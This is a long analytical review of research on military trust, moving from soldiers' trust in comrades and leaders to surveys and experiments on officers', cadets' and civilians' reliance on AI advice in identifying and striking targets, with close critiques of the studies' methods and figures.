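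Soldiers can place trust in a cause as well as in people. *What Sustains Wars*, a study of the will to fight, includes interviews with combatants on the front against Islamic State, who brought up trust unprompted. A Kurdish fighter from the PKK named his leader and the value of being Kurdish. A Peshmerga fighter trusted Kurdistan but not Iraq, because the Iraqi army had run away. *What Sustains Wars* treats both answers as beliefs about reliability and commitment, but the second rests on a record of performance, which could also be a basis for trusting a machine.

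### Friendship or competence at the task

The argument about small groups resumed after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For *Why They Fight*, Leonard Wong and his fellow researchers interviewed Iraqi prisoners of war and then American troops who had just come out of battle. The researchers concluded that the Americans fought for each other, although many also spoke of freedom and democracy. In their account, close ties make a soldier unwilling to fail his friends and assure him that somebody is looking out for him.

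Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin disputed this in 2006. They distinguished social cohesion, which is how much the members of a group like one another, from task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to the group's goal. A 1994 review of 49 studies by Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper had found that the link between cohesion and performance came mainly from commitment to the task, and that success had a stronger effect on cohesion than the reverse. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin added that the Iraq interviews could not show that friendship had made soldiers fight better, because they included no measure of how well anyone had fought. The dispute mattered politically because the United States then barred openly gay people from serving on the ground that their presence would damage cohesion.

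Others doubted that the two kinds can be separated so neatly. Anthony King, a sociologist who studied British marines, traced cohesion to drills and the standard words soldiers use to coordinate, which strangers can share if they have had the same training. Guy Siebold, a longtime researcher on cohesion for the US Army, replied that the core of cohesion is trust among members and a capacity for teamwork. On Siebold's view, a soldier who says "I trust him" may mean that the man will not abandon him, that he shoots accurately, or both.

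Someone taking advice needs to separate trust in a comrade's honesty and effort from trust in his skill. Friendship is good evidence that the comrade on the roof is honest and is really looking, but poor evidence that he can tell a rifle from a spade at dusk. Joint training is better evidence of that skill, provided the training included that task and someone recorded the results. The evidence for task cohesion concerns how well groups perform, and does not settle whether close friends give each other more accurate reports than colleagues who are only well drilled.

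### What soldiers look for in a leader

Patrick Sweeney was a US Army officer studying for a doctorate in social psychology when General David Petraeus asked him to join the invasion of Iraq. He quickly designed questionnaires and gave them to officers, non-commissioned officers and enlisted soldiers in the field. Wake Forest University's *Patrick Sweeney research featured in ‘The 3 C’s of Trust’* places the survey during the fight for Baghdad. The introduction to an excerpt by Sweeney in *The Importance of Moral Courage* dates it to May 2003, several weeks after the city fell. If the later date is right, the soldiers were describing recent combat from memory, at a time when they were in less danger but not yet safe.

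The excerpt's introduction lists ten attributes of a leader whom soldiers could trust in combat, in order of importance:

1. competence
2. loyalty
3. honesty and integrity
4. leading by example
5. self-control under stress
6. confidence
7. physical and moral courage
8. sharing information
9. a personal connection with subordinates
10. a strong sense of duty

Competence here covers decision-making, judgement and technical knowledge. Sweeney, Matthews and Lester (2011), in *Leading in Dangerous Situations*, explain that it ranks first because soldiers depend on their leaders to complete the mission at the least risk to their troops. *Trust After Just 45 Seconds?*, an experiment on first impressions of leaders, cites a similar result from American combat personnel. A leader's skill in using tactics at critical moments predicted their trust far better than friendliness or willingness to involve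 others. The paper also cites contrary research, in which listening to followers' ideas helped a military leader win trust quickly.

Good will also matters. Loyalty comes second in the ranking, and soldiers may read competence itself as a form of care, since an incompetent leader can get them killed however fond of them he is. A National Defense University Press handbook for American officers quotes the scholar Harold Winton as saying that, in war, professional skill is a better sign of concern for subordinates than humility or an approachable manner. Some of the answers Sweeney collected combine several grounds for trust. One staff sergeant valued a leader strong enough to stand up to the company commander, so that the fire-support team did its proper job instead of serving as machine gunners. Doing so takes courage, loyalty and enough knowledge to see that the commander is misusing the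 team.

Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton (2009), in *Trust and Influence in Combat*, tested a fuller model on data from combat and then on data from outside combat. In the model, leaders earn trust by cooperating with subordinates and by showing competence and good character, and the organisation helps when its rules encourage leaders to cooperate. The more subordinates trusted a leader, the more influence they accepted from him. The model fitted both sets of data, which makes it plausible, but other causal orders may fit too. For example, a soldier may come to trust a leader after following him safely through a battle.

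Relations between leaders and followers also seem to be closer in combat. Sweeney and colleagues cite studies, including Stouffer's, that found more cooperation and more care for one another in combat than in safer settings. It is less clear how trust changes as the fighting approaches. A ranking taken once cannot show whether a platoon's trust in its lieutenant rose or fell in the week before it crossed the border, so researchers would have to question the same soldiers at least twice.

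### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander states the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. This requires more trust than having leaders supervise everything. The US Army's 2019 doctrine lists mutual trust among the principles of mission command because radios fail and situations change, so soldiers often have to act before a superior can approve.

At the checkpoint, a company commander might order the crew to keep bombs away from a bridge while letting market traffic through. He then depends on the gunner to use sense when nobody is watching and to report truthfully afterwards. The gunner, in turn, needs to believe that the aim is worth the risk, that the promised reinforcements exist and that the commander will defend him after an honest mistake. If he expects blame for any misjudgement, he may follow every label on the screen, because "the system flagged him"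 is easier to defend than his own reading of a shepherd's walk. He then relies on the software mainly because he distrusts his commander, rather than because it is accurate.

False reports do the most damage to this arrangement, since the commander bases decisions on what subordinates tell him. In *From active duty to activism*, a study of Israeli veterans, a veteran it calls Moshe recalls spending ten months preparing for an operation with a unit he thought unready. He says that his commander told superiors the force was prepared while the soldiers around him kept silent. The operation went ahead, and the unit had a very difficult encounter with the enemy. The study presents this one veteran's account as an example of betrayal, not as evidence of how often such things happen.

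The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that two-thirds of the American troops questioned in a peacetime survey did not believe they could take their service's senior leaders at their word. The project's director, a retired colonel, said that field officers assessed their units frankly, but that superiors made the assessments look better as they passed them up. Soldiers may therefore trust the sergeant beside them but distrust headquarters, including the advice in its intelligence summaries.

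Much of the writing on mission command recommends trust without measuring it. For example, Caragea (2026) proposes a model in which trust and shared understanding let units act faster without abandoning legal and ethical limits. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the model is conceptual, and trust could also help a unit carry out a bad plan faster.

### A survey experiment at the war colleges

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College. These are senior officers, mostly aged 36 to 55, from whom the services choose generals and admirals. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 ratings, and calls the group a convenience sample that does not represent the American military.

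The method was a conjoint experiment, in which the researcher varies many features of a described object at random and works out afterwards which ones moved people's ratings. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. In each scenario, nine features varied:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
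- the purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection, relaying communications or protection
- precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- regulation (none, American or international)
- which other country had adopted the technology

The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. He then estimated the average change in trust when one feature changed and the others varied at random.

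| Feature | Compared with | Shift in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest band of civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

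The platform made no clear difference to trust, and neither did which other countries used the technology, even when they included China or Russia. Full autonomy reduced trust most when the task was a strike. Officers also rated fully manual systems lower than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as little automation as possible.

Apart from civilian casualties, the effects are modest. Going from moderate to maximum precision changed trust by less than half a step on the five-point scale. Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint, compared with 0.68 for shared control. Of the averages Lushenko reports, only the one for the highest civilian toll, at 0.47, fell below the midpoint. He concludes that officers are sceptical of AI and that their trust depends on its features. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first,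 because officers expressed mild trust in most of the systems described.

The largest effect also has little to do with accuracy. A weapon can work exactly as its designers intended and still kill many civilians. One officer distrusted any system that caused a thousand or more civilian casualties to save two soldiers or fewer, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, weighing these lives is judgement, whereas the rating for precision concerns prediction. A single question about trust covered both. The scenarios also gave the casualties as known results, but a gunner has to decide before he knows them.

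Another officer wanted precision "above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, but that figure could mean several things. The imaginary checkpoint software clears 95% of villagers, yet a third of its alarms are false. An officer who asked for 95% and got this software might feel that the manufacturer had misled him.

### Cadets and soldiers elsewhere

In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the university programme that trains many American officers. They trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did. They also tolerated less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. Lushenko treats this as a generational difference and rejects the idea that the cadets were merely too optimistic.

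The two groups differ in experience as well as age. The senior officers had decades of service, and some had presumably seen equipment fail or answered for other people's mistakes, which the cadets had not. Lushenko's later paper cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of AI, which fits poorly with the simple idea that growing up with digital technology makes people trust AI. If experience explains the gap, it should close as the cadets are promoted, but testing this would require a survey that follows them over time.

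In 2024, Lushenko also published a study of cadets' attitudes to AI in war with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Lushenko says it found, like the officers' survey, that military people do not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines. He also cites it as evidence that they distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders on strategy.

There is less evidence from other countries. Researchers have surveyed Australian and Korean soldiers about AI, but Lushenko considers those studies descriptive and says they do not address the trust needed to work alongside a machine. In a 2025 study that he cites in his later paper, senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans.

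### Support without trust

One war-college officer wrote that he would never fully trust AI, however good it became, but that he had to balance this against the fact that AI "is a big part of our future". He was prepared to accept AI without fully trusting it. Supporting a system means thinking that one's side should have it or use it, and a person can have good reasons for that without being willing to depend on the system. For instance, the alternative may be worse, or superiors may already have decided to use it.

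In 2023, Sarah Kreps, Lushenko and their colleagues found that the American public was more willing to see AI-enabled technology used, in applications such as armed drones and self-driving cars, than to trust it. They called this a trust paradox. The war-college experiment measured only trust, so it cannot show how large the gap is among officers. Trust and support for use may, however, respond to different things. Earlier research by Michael Horowitz found that rivalry with other countries can raise public support for autonomous weapons, whereas the war-college officers' trust hardly changed when a rival had the technology. The two studies surveyed different groups and used different questions, which limits the comparison.

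A gap between support and trust matters once equipment reaches a unit. Officers who support a system will buy it and include it in their plans. But if the crews do not trust it, they may check every output or constantly override it, making the unit slower than planned. A survey that measured only support would not reveal this problem.

Soldiers can also trust a machine to perform well without supporting its use. An officer may be sure that a fully autonomous gun would hit what it aimed at but still oppose using one because nobody would be accountable for the deaths.

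### Different grounds for different advisers

Surveys use different questions to measure soldiers' trust in comrades, commanders and AI, so the answers can't be put on one scale, but the reasons soldiers give can still be compared.

| Adviser | Grounds that soldiers cite |
|---|---|
| Comrade | Watching one's back, commitment to the group, doing a share of the task |
| Direct leader | Competence first, then loyalty, honesty and example |
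| Senior leadership | Whether its statements are true |
| AI-enabled technology | Precision, human control, few civilian casualties, value to the mission, outside regulation |

Performance matters for trust in both leaders and machines, but soldiers also want to know whether a leader is loyal and honest. They could hardly ask that of software, and the officers seem to have looked instead to the people around it, both a human who keeps some control and a regulator. Regulation made a difference of 0.09, about as much as the degree of autonomy. One officer trusted American oversight but also wanted international oversight to ensure compliance with international law. This is close to what Lee and See call purpose, though it concerns the institutions that use the software more than the designers who built it.

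Trust in people can also carry over to a system. *Personal health monitoring in the armed forces*, a study of a Dutch programme during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that every user who responded considered trust essential to taking part, and that this trust depended on their commander and the organisation. One said he went where his commander sent him "sort of blindly" because that trust had never let him down. Lushenko similarly cites evidence that people sometimes judge AI by watching how others treat it. A gunner may rely on the software's label "armed" because his sergeant does, which is a sensible shortcut if the sergeant has tested the software at dusk, but otherwise means relying on someone else's guess.

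Distance may also explain some of what people describe as distrust of machines. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed the American specialists who direct air strikes for ground troops. According to Lushenko, the specialists trusted aircraft with a pilot on board more than drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators contested the findings. Human pilots fly these drones remotely, so the preference cannot have been for a human over an algorithm. The specialists may have preferred a pilot who was closer to the danger, or an aircraft that they believed worked better.

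### The limits of asking

Soldiers fill in questionnaires when they have time to think. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Under such pressure, a gunner may follow a label that he would rate 2 out of 5 for trust, or ignore one that he would rate 4. Sweeney surveyed soldiers much closer to combat, but they reported what they valued, and he did not observe whom they obeyed. An army officer gave out the questionnaires, which may have made some soldiers careful about what they wrote.

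Researchers also use the word "trust" for different things. *Trust then talk or talk then trust?* followed American and British headquarters through a training exercise and measured trust by asking participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each group was to contribute to the mission's success. This rating is a forecast, so somebody could give a rival brigade a 9 and still decline to depend on it for anything. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which is close to reliance. However, Lushenko lets each officer decide what "trust" means on the rating scale.

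People who are asked about AI also picture different systems. The war-college scenarios described a "new AI-enabled military technology" that might be on the ground or in space and might strike targets or relay messages. Few of these resemble software that labels a figure at a checkpoint and leaves a person to decide whether to shoot. Lushenko's 2024 article presents the October 2023 survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield, while his 2026 paper presents it as evidence about advice on strategy. He argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, but suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the experiment with scenarios written for strategic decisions. The survey did not measure how officers would rate a ranked list of targets or a casualty list.

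Some of the links between trust and its supposed benefits come from questionnaires that measured both at once. *Keeping up Spirits* asked 1,413 Dutch soldiers in the international force in Afghanistan to rate their trust in leaders at three levels and their own morale. Soldiers with high morale may simply rate all their leaders higher.

The surveys also do not measure whether the trust was deserved. That would require comparing each soldier's trust with the adviser's record of right and wrong reports, but the lieutenants in Iraq had no such record, and the AI in the scenarios did not exist. The officers' trust did rise with the stated precision, as Lee and See's idea of resolution requires. Whether an average trust of 0.70 for the most precise systems is too high or too low depends on how often a real system would be wrong.

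## Experiments on identifying targets with human or algorithmic advice

Unlike a survey about trust, an experiment lets researchers set how often an adviser is right and observe what people do with its advice. Two research groups have run such experiments on identifying military targets, one with pictures of aircraft and the other with a simulated drone mission.

Their experiments follow the same sequence. A participant looks at a picture and decides whether it shows a friend or an enemy. An adviser then gives its own answer, and the participant either keeps the first answer or switches. Since only two answers are possible, every round falls into one of four rows:

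| First answer | Advice | Participant keeps the answer | Participant switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement, with nothing to reject | Rare |
| Right | Wrong | Sound rejection | Mistaken reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Needless rejection | Sound reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | Rare |

Only the two middle rows are very informative about reliance, because a participant who keeps the first answer when the adviser agrees may trust the adviser completely or may be ignoring it.

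In all of these experiments, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was no more accurate than a coin toss. The participants could not have known this in advance. Anyone who could identify the pictures better than chance would have done best to ignore the advice, except as a prompt to look again.

Real equipment often gives its advice before the user has decided. The checkpoint software draws its box while the gunner is still looking, so its label may influence him more than advice that arrives after his decision. These experiments also can't measure errors of omission.

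### Friendly or enemy aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

The participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The identifying features were partly covered in the first five of these rounds, and one feature was completely hidden in the last five.

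After the first answer, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile. A sentence on the screen described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, or as still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, no advice was given and the first answer was final.

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The human analyst persuaded people more often than the AI when both were described as extensively tested, but less often when both were described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning. However, describing an adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points for either kind of adviser.

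People who were better at the task switched less. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, because people who are worse at identifying aircraft have more to gain from a second opinion. The exception was advice from the well-tested human analyst, after which people switched about 24% of the time however well they had done in practice.

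The practice scores also raise doubts about the whole experiment. Participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, even though they had no time pressure and nothing covered the picture. Many evidently could not do the task or were not trying. A person who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the adviser's answer, so some of the switching may reflect indifference more than trust in the adviser.

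### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They measured background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined familiarity, experience and knowledge. Familiarity covered how much people had heard or learned about AI. Experience covered programming and using applications they recognised as AI, and two quiz questions measured knowledge.

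They expected reliance to rise and then fall along this index. On their account, someone who knows nothing about AI is wary of it. Someone who knows a little overestimates their own understanding, a pattern that psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect, and so relies on AI too readily. Someone who knows a lot is aware of how it fails. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice, adjusted for age, education and other differences, does rise and fall:

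| Part of the index | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The data support the rise better than the fall. The published coefficients for the combined index put the peak at a score of about 0.42 and give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, they give about 20%, the same as at the start of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample provides little evidence of how real experts behave. In the unadjusted data, switching peaks at a lower score, around 0.2.

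The curve also measures switching, which is not the same as automation bias, because half the advice was right and some of the people near the peak were correcting their own mistakes. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn separate switches that corrected an error from switches that introduced one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well, but it compares different people at one moment, so it does not establish that taking a course on AI would improve a soldier's use of advice in the same way.

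### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They offered all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course a small amount of course credit for taking part, and 236 completed the task. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

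The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the visible features. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues therefore also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The predicted probability of following the wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The two pairs of figures reflect much the same result, but the second is based on about half as many rounds. The second pair is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people will follow bad advice. The estimate for cadets is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4%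 to 12.1%, because it is based on only about 20 mistakes.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but not because they disliked AI. On a trust scale from 0 to 1 they averaged 0.61, slightly above the civilians' 0.59. They were more positive about AI's benefits but less convinced of its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, whereas among civilians agreement led by 27 points. Attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for the other differences, so a commander could have learned little about these people's reliance by asking whether they trusted AI.

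The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. They switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%). Among the matched civilians, both the testing status and the type of adviser had little effect.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' rule is sensible in ordinary life, where tested advisers are usually more accurate, but in the experiment the sentence about testing was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. The cadets were responding to a credible description, and would presumably have responded the same way to a manufacturer's empty claim.

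Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets judged the tool's output by its "own confidence indicators", but the experiment contained no such indicator. A gunner can use a confidence score to see that the software's output for a particular figure is uncertain, whereas a sentence about past testing applies equally to every figure that day.

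### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. They infer that both groups discounted correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their reluctance to take good advice. This is hard to believe given the number of rounds.

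According to the paper, the analysis included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Random advice does this about half the time, however skilled the participant is. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and 44% of their rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 easy rounds with AI advice. About 260 of these would have been contradictions. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so their total almost certainly includes the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The civilians' total of 1,592 fits the same explanation.

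If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, it was right in 258. Kahn and colleagues classify 229 of these as rejections of correct advice. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in at least 89% of those 258 rounds, but they were actually right 77% of the time.

A simpler explanation is the coding, which defines following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected the AI. This groups the agreements in the first row of the four-row table with the needless rejections in the third.

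The practice scores indicate how much this could inflate the figure. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 of the 516 rounds. Rejecting it every time would account for about 12% of rounds, not 44%. The time limit probably made their first answers worse, but even if only 60% were right, the maximum would be 20%. Neither the tables nor the appendix divides the rounds by first answer, so the true rate is unknown.

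The similar totals for cadets and civilians therefore do not show similar aversion. The civilians had been right in only 52% of practice rounds, so they probably made more mistakes that the AI could correct and had more chances to refuse a correction. The cadets might be less averse than the civilians, as Kahn and colleagues originally predicted. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier appendix used a stricter rule, which counted accurate use only when the first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the participant switched. Applying that rule to the cadets' data would probably show whether they were less averse.

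Even a corrected count would measure reluctance to change one's mind, which people can show whoever is advising them. Algorithm aversion usually means, as in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025), a preference for people over algorithms that generally do better. Cadets in the experiment switched answers about as often on the AI's advice as on the human analysts', which is some evidence against a specific aversion to algorithms. The automation-bias figures do not have the coding problem, because a participant can switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one.

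The paper's switching rates are also inconsistent. Its summary tables give rates of 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets in rounds with advice, but the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the table figures only to about 20% and 12%. The text's figures are roughly half those in the tables, possibly because they count switches in one direction only, such as from right to wrong, but the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched about 40% less often than civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rate for either group. The figures on stated testing belong to the lower, unexplained set.

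### Cadets and civilians three years apart

The two groups differ in more than military education. All the cadets attended the American academy at West Point, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets' practice scores suggest that they understood the task and made an effort, whereas the civilians' scores were close to what guessing would produce. Adjusting for sex and practice scores did not remove the difference in automation bias, which strengthens the study's findings. But because every cadet attended the same academy, no adjustment can separate its effect from the effects of nationality or motivation.

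The comparison also cannot separate these factors from the passage of time. The civilians answered in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. By May 2025 many students had presumably seen a chatbot invent a fact. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on familiarity with new technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is sound, but the second is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's own theory, in which exposure to AI changes how people use its advice. University-educated people under 25 are also more likely than the average person to have had that exposure. Kahn and colleagues concede that the cadets' higher scores for AI background partly reflect the intervening years. A fairer comparison would give the task to American cadets and civilian students in the same month.

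It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI explains the result. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further towards the well-informed end of the curve. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But the adjusted curve from 2022 peaks at about 0.42, so if that curve applied, the cadets should have been close to the point of greatest reliance. The comparison is rough because the later study weighted the parts of the index differently, but background in AI did not predict mistaken reliance in that study's own analysis either.

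Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants and experienced officers might do better or worse, and a sleep-deprived gunner might behave differently from both groups.

### Random advice in a simulated drone war

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much heavier deference in two experiments, the first in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates and the second online with 423 American adults.

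Participants imagined themselves in charge of a drone that flew to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Four photographs carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

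The researchers tried to make participants take the task seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also warned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot told participants that it could process such images but was fallible, and that the decision was theirs. In fact, it could not analyse the photographs, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds whether or not they were right.

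| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept the identification after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision on firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's disagreement thus lowered the students' accuracy by about 18 percentage points and the online group's by about 24. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, and people almost never changed an answer it supported, so accuracy over the whole mission fell by roughly half as much.

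In both experiments, people's confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot happened to agree with them, though their answers did not change. Confidence fell by 8 or 9 points when people kept their answer after the robot disagreed. Worthless agreement would thus have made a crew more confident without giving them any better reason to be.

Participants changed their minds less readily when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot. This would fit research on Israeli personnel, described by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, in which soldiers were averse to algorithms when approving strikes with high collateral damage.

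A humanlike appearance had little effect. In the laboratory, some students faced a life-sized robot with a moving face and hands, while others saw it projected on a screen. The two groups' decisions did not differ measurably. The online experiment compared an animated humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke in the same way, and the same box giving its verdicts in text. When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their identification in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of cases respectively. Conversation may have increased the robot's influence by 3 or 4 percentage points, but a human shape had no visible effect. People who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more, regardless of its appearance.

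### Why deference was heavier in the drone task

The cadets' 3.9% and the online group's 67.3% measure different things. The first is the share of all easy rounds with AI advice in which cadets adopted a wrong answer, and the second is the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer, rightly or wrongly. The tabulated switching rates allow a closer comparison. Advice in the aircraft task contradicted the first answer about half the time, so if every switch followed a disagreement, the rate after disagreement is about double the overall rate.

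| Group | Switched, all rounds with advice | Switched after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 14% | About 28% |
| Matched civilians, same aircraft task | 23% | About 46% |
| Students, drone task | About 30% | 58% |
| Online adults, drone task | About 35% | 67% |

The gap is now much smaller, though still large for the cadets. If the lower switching rates in Kahn and colleagues' text are correct, the figures for the aircraft task after disagreement fall to about 13% and 23%.

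Part of the remaining difference is probably due to who took part, since civilians switched more often than cadets on the same aircraft task. But the matched civilians switched less often than the participants in the drone task, so the tasks or the advisers probably mattered too.

In the drone task, participants saw each photograph for less than a second and had to rely on their memory of the symbol by the time the robot spoke. Holbrook and colleagues had adjusted the difficulty in advance so that people would have some reason to defer to the robot. Average confidence in the first answer was only about 55 out of 100. It was around 50 among those who changed their answer after a disagreement and around 66 among those who kept it. In the easy aircraft rounds, by contrast, the visible features were enough to determine the answer.

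This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The harder aircraft rounds hid one feature entirely, so participants could no longer verify the advice. Yet switching rose by only about 4 percentage points in the nine-country sample, perhaps because so many people in that sample were already guessing in the easy rounds.

The participants also had different grounds for judging their own ability. Before the aircraft task, the cadets had five practice rounds with feedback, which could show them that they were usually right. Holbrook and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, and their robot always agreed with the participant in the single practice round. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. This belief in the robot's greater ability was mistaken, but it made following the robot reasonable when the two disagreed.

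The robot disagreed with participants in six of 12 rounds, which gave them reason to suspect it but not to be certain. If a student who was right 72% of the time had worked with an honest robot that was right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would have disagreed in about four rounds on average. They would have disagreed in six or more rounds by chance in about one mission in six. The participants did show automation bias, but many of them may have reasoned sensibly from the little they knew.

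Social pressure is a weaker explanation. The talking robots repeated their disagreement and thanked people who came to agree with them, while the adviser in the aircraft task gave one written recommendation. But the version that gave its identifications only as text still persuaded people in 65.1% of disagreements.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their experiments cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a comrade who claims to have seen the symbol. The aircraft experiments included both, and neither the cadets nor the matched civilians treated the AI and the human analyst very differently. However, the AI and the analyst were equally unreliable, so participants did not have to work out which was better under particular conditions, such as at dusk, as a gunner would need to.

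## Experiments on approving strikes and deciding to shoot

Even after an aircraft or a building has been correctly identified, someone must decide whether to attack it. Researchers in Israel and Australia have studied this decision with military participants. In Israel, participants approved or refused strikes based on information from someone else. In Australia, trainee officers watched a stranger approach their colleagues and decided whether to shoot. Neither group simply followed the software's recommendations.

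### Strikes recommended by software or by an analyst

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested its effect in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants took an experimental survey in which they judged intelligence, from either AI or human analysts, about a target in a simulated scenario. The researchers thought participants might defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer people because of AI's limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for it.

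Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that this was especially so when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property near the target. He does not give the size of the difference, and he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The pattern fits earlier research, summarised by Horowitz and Kahn, in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. The West Point cadets, by contrast, followed an AI and a human analyst about equally often, but they were only naming aircraft and had the picture in front of them.

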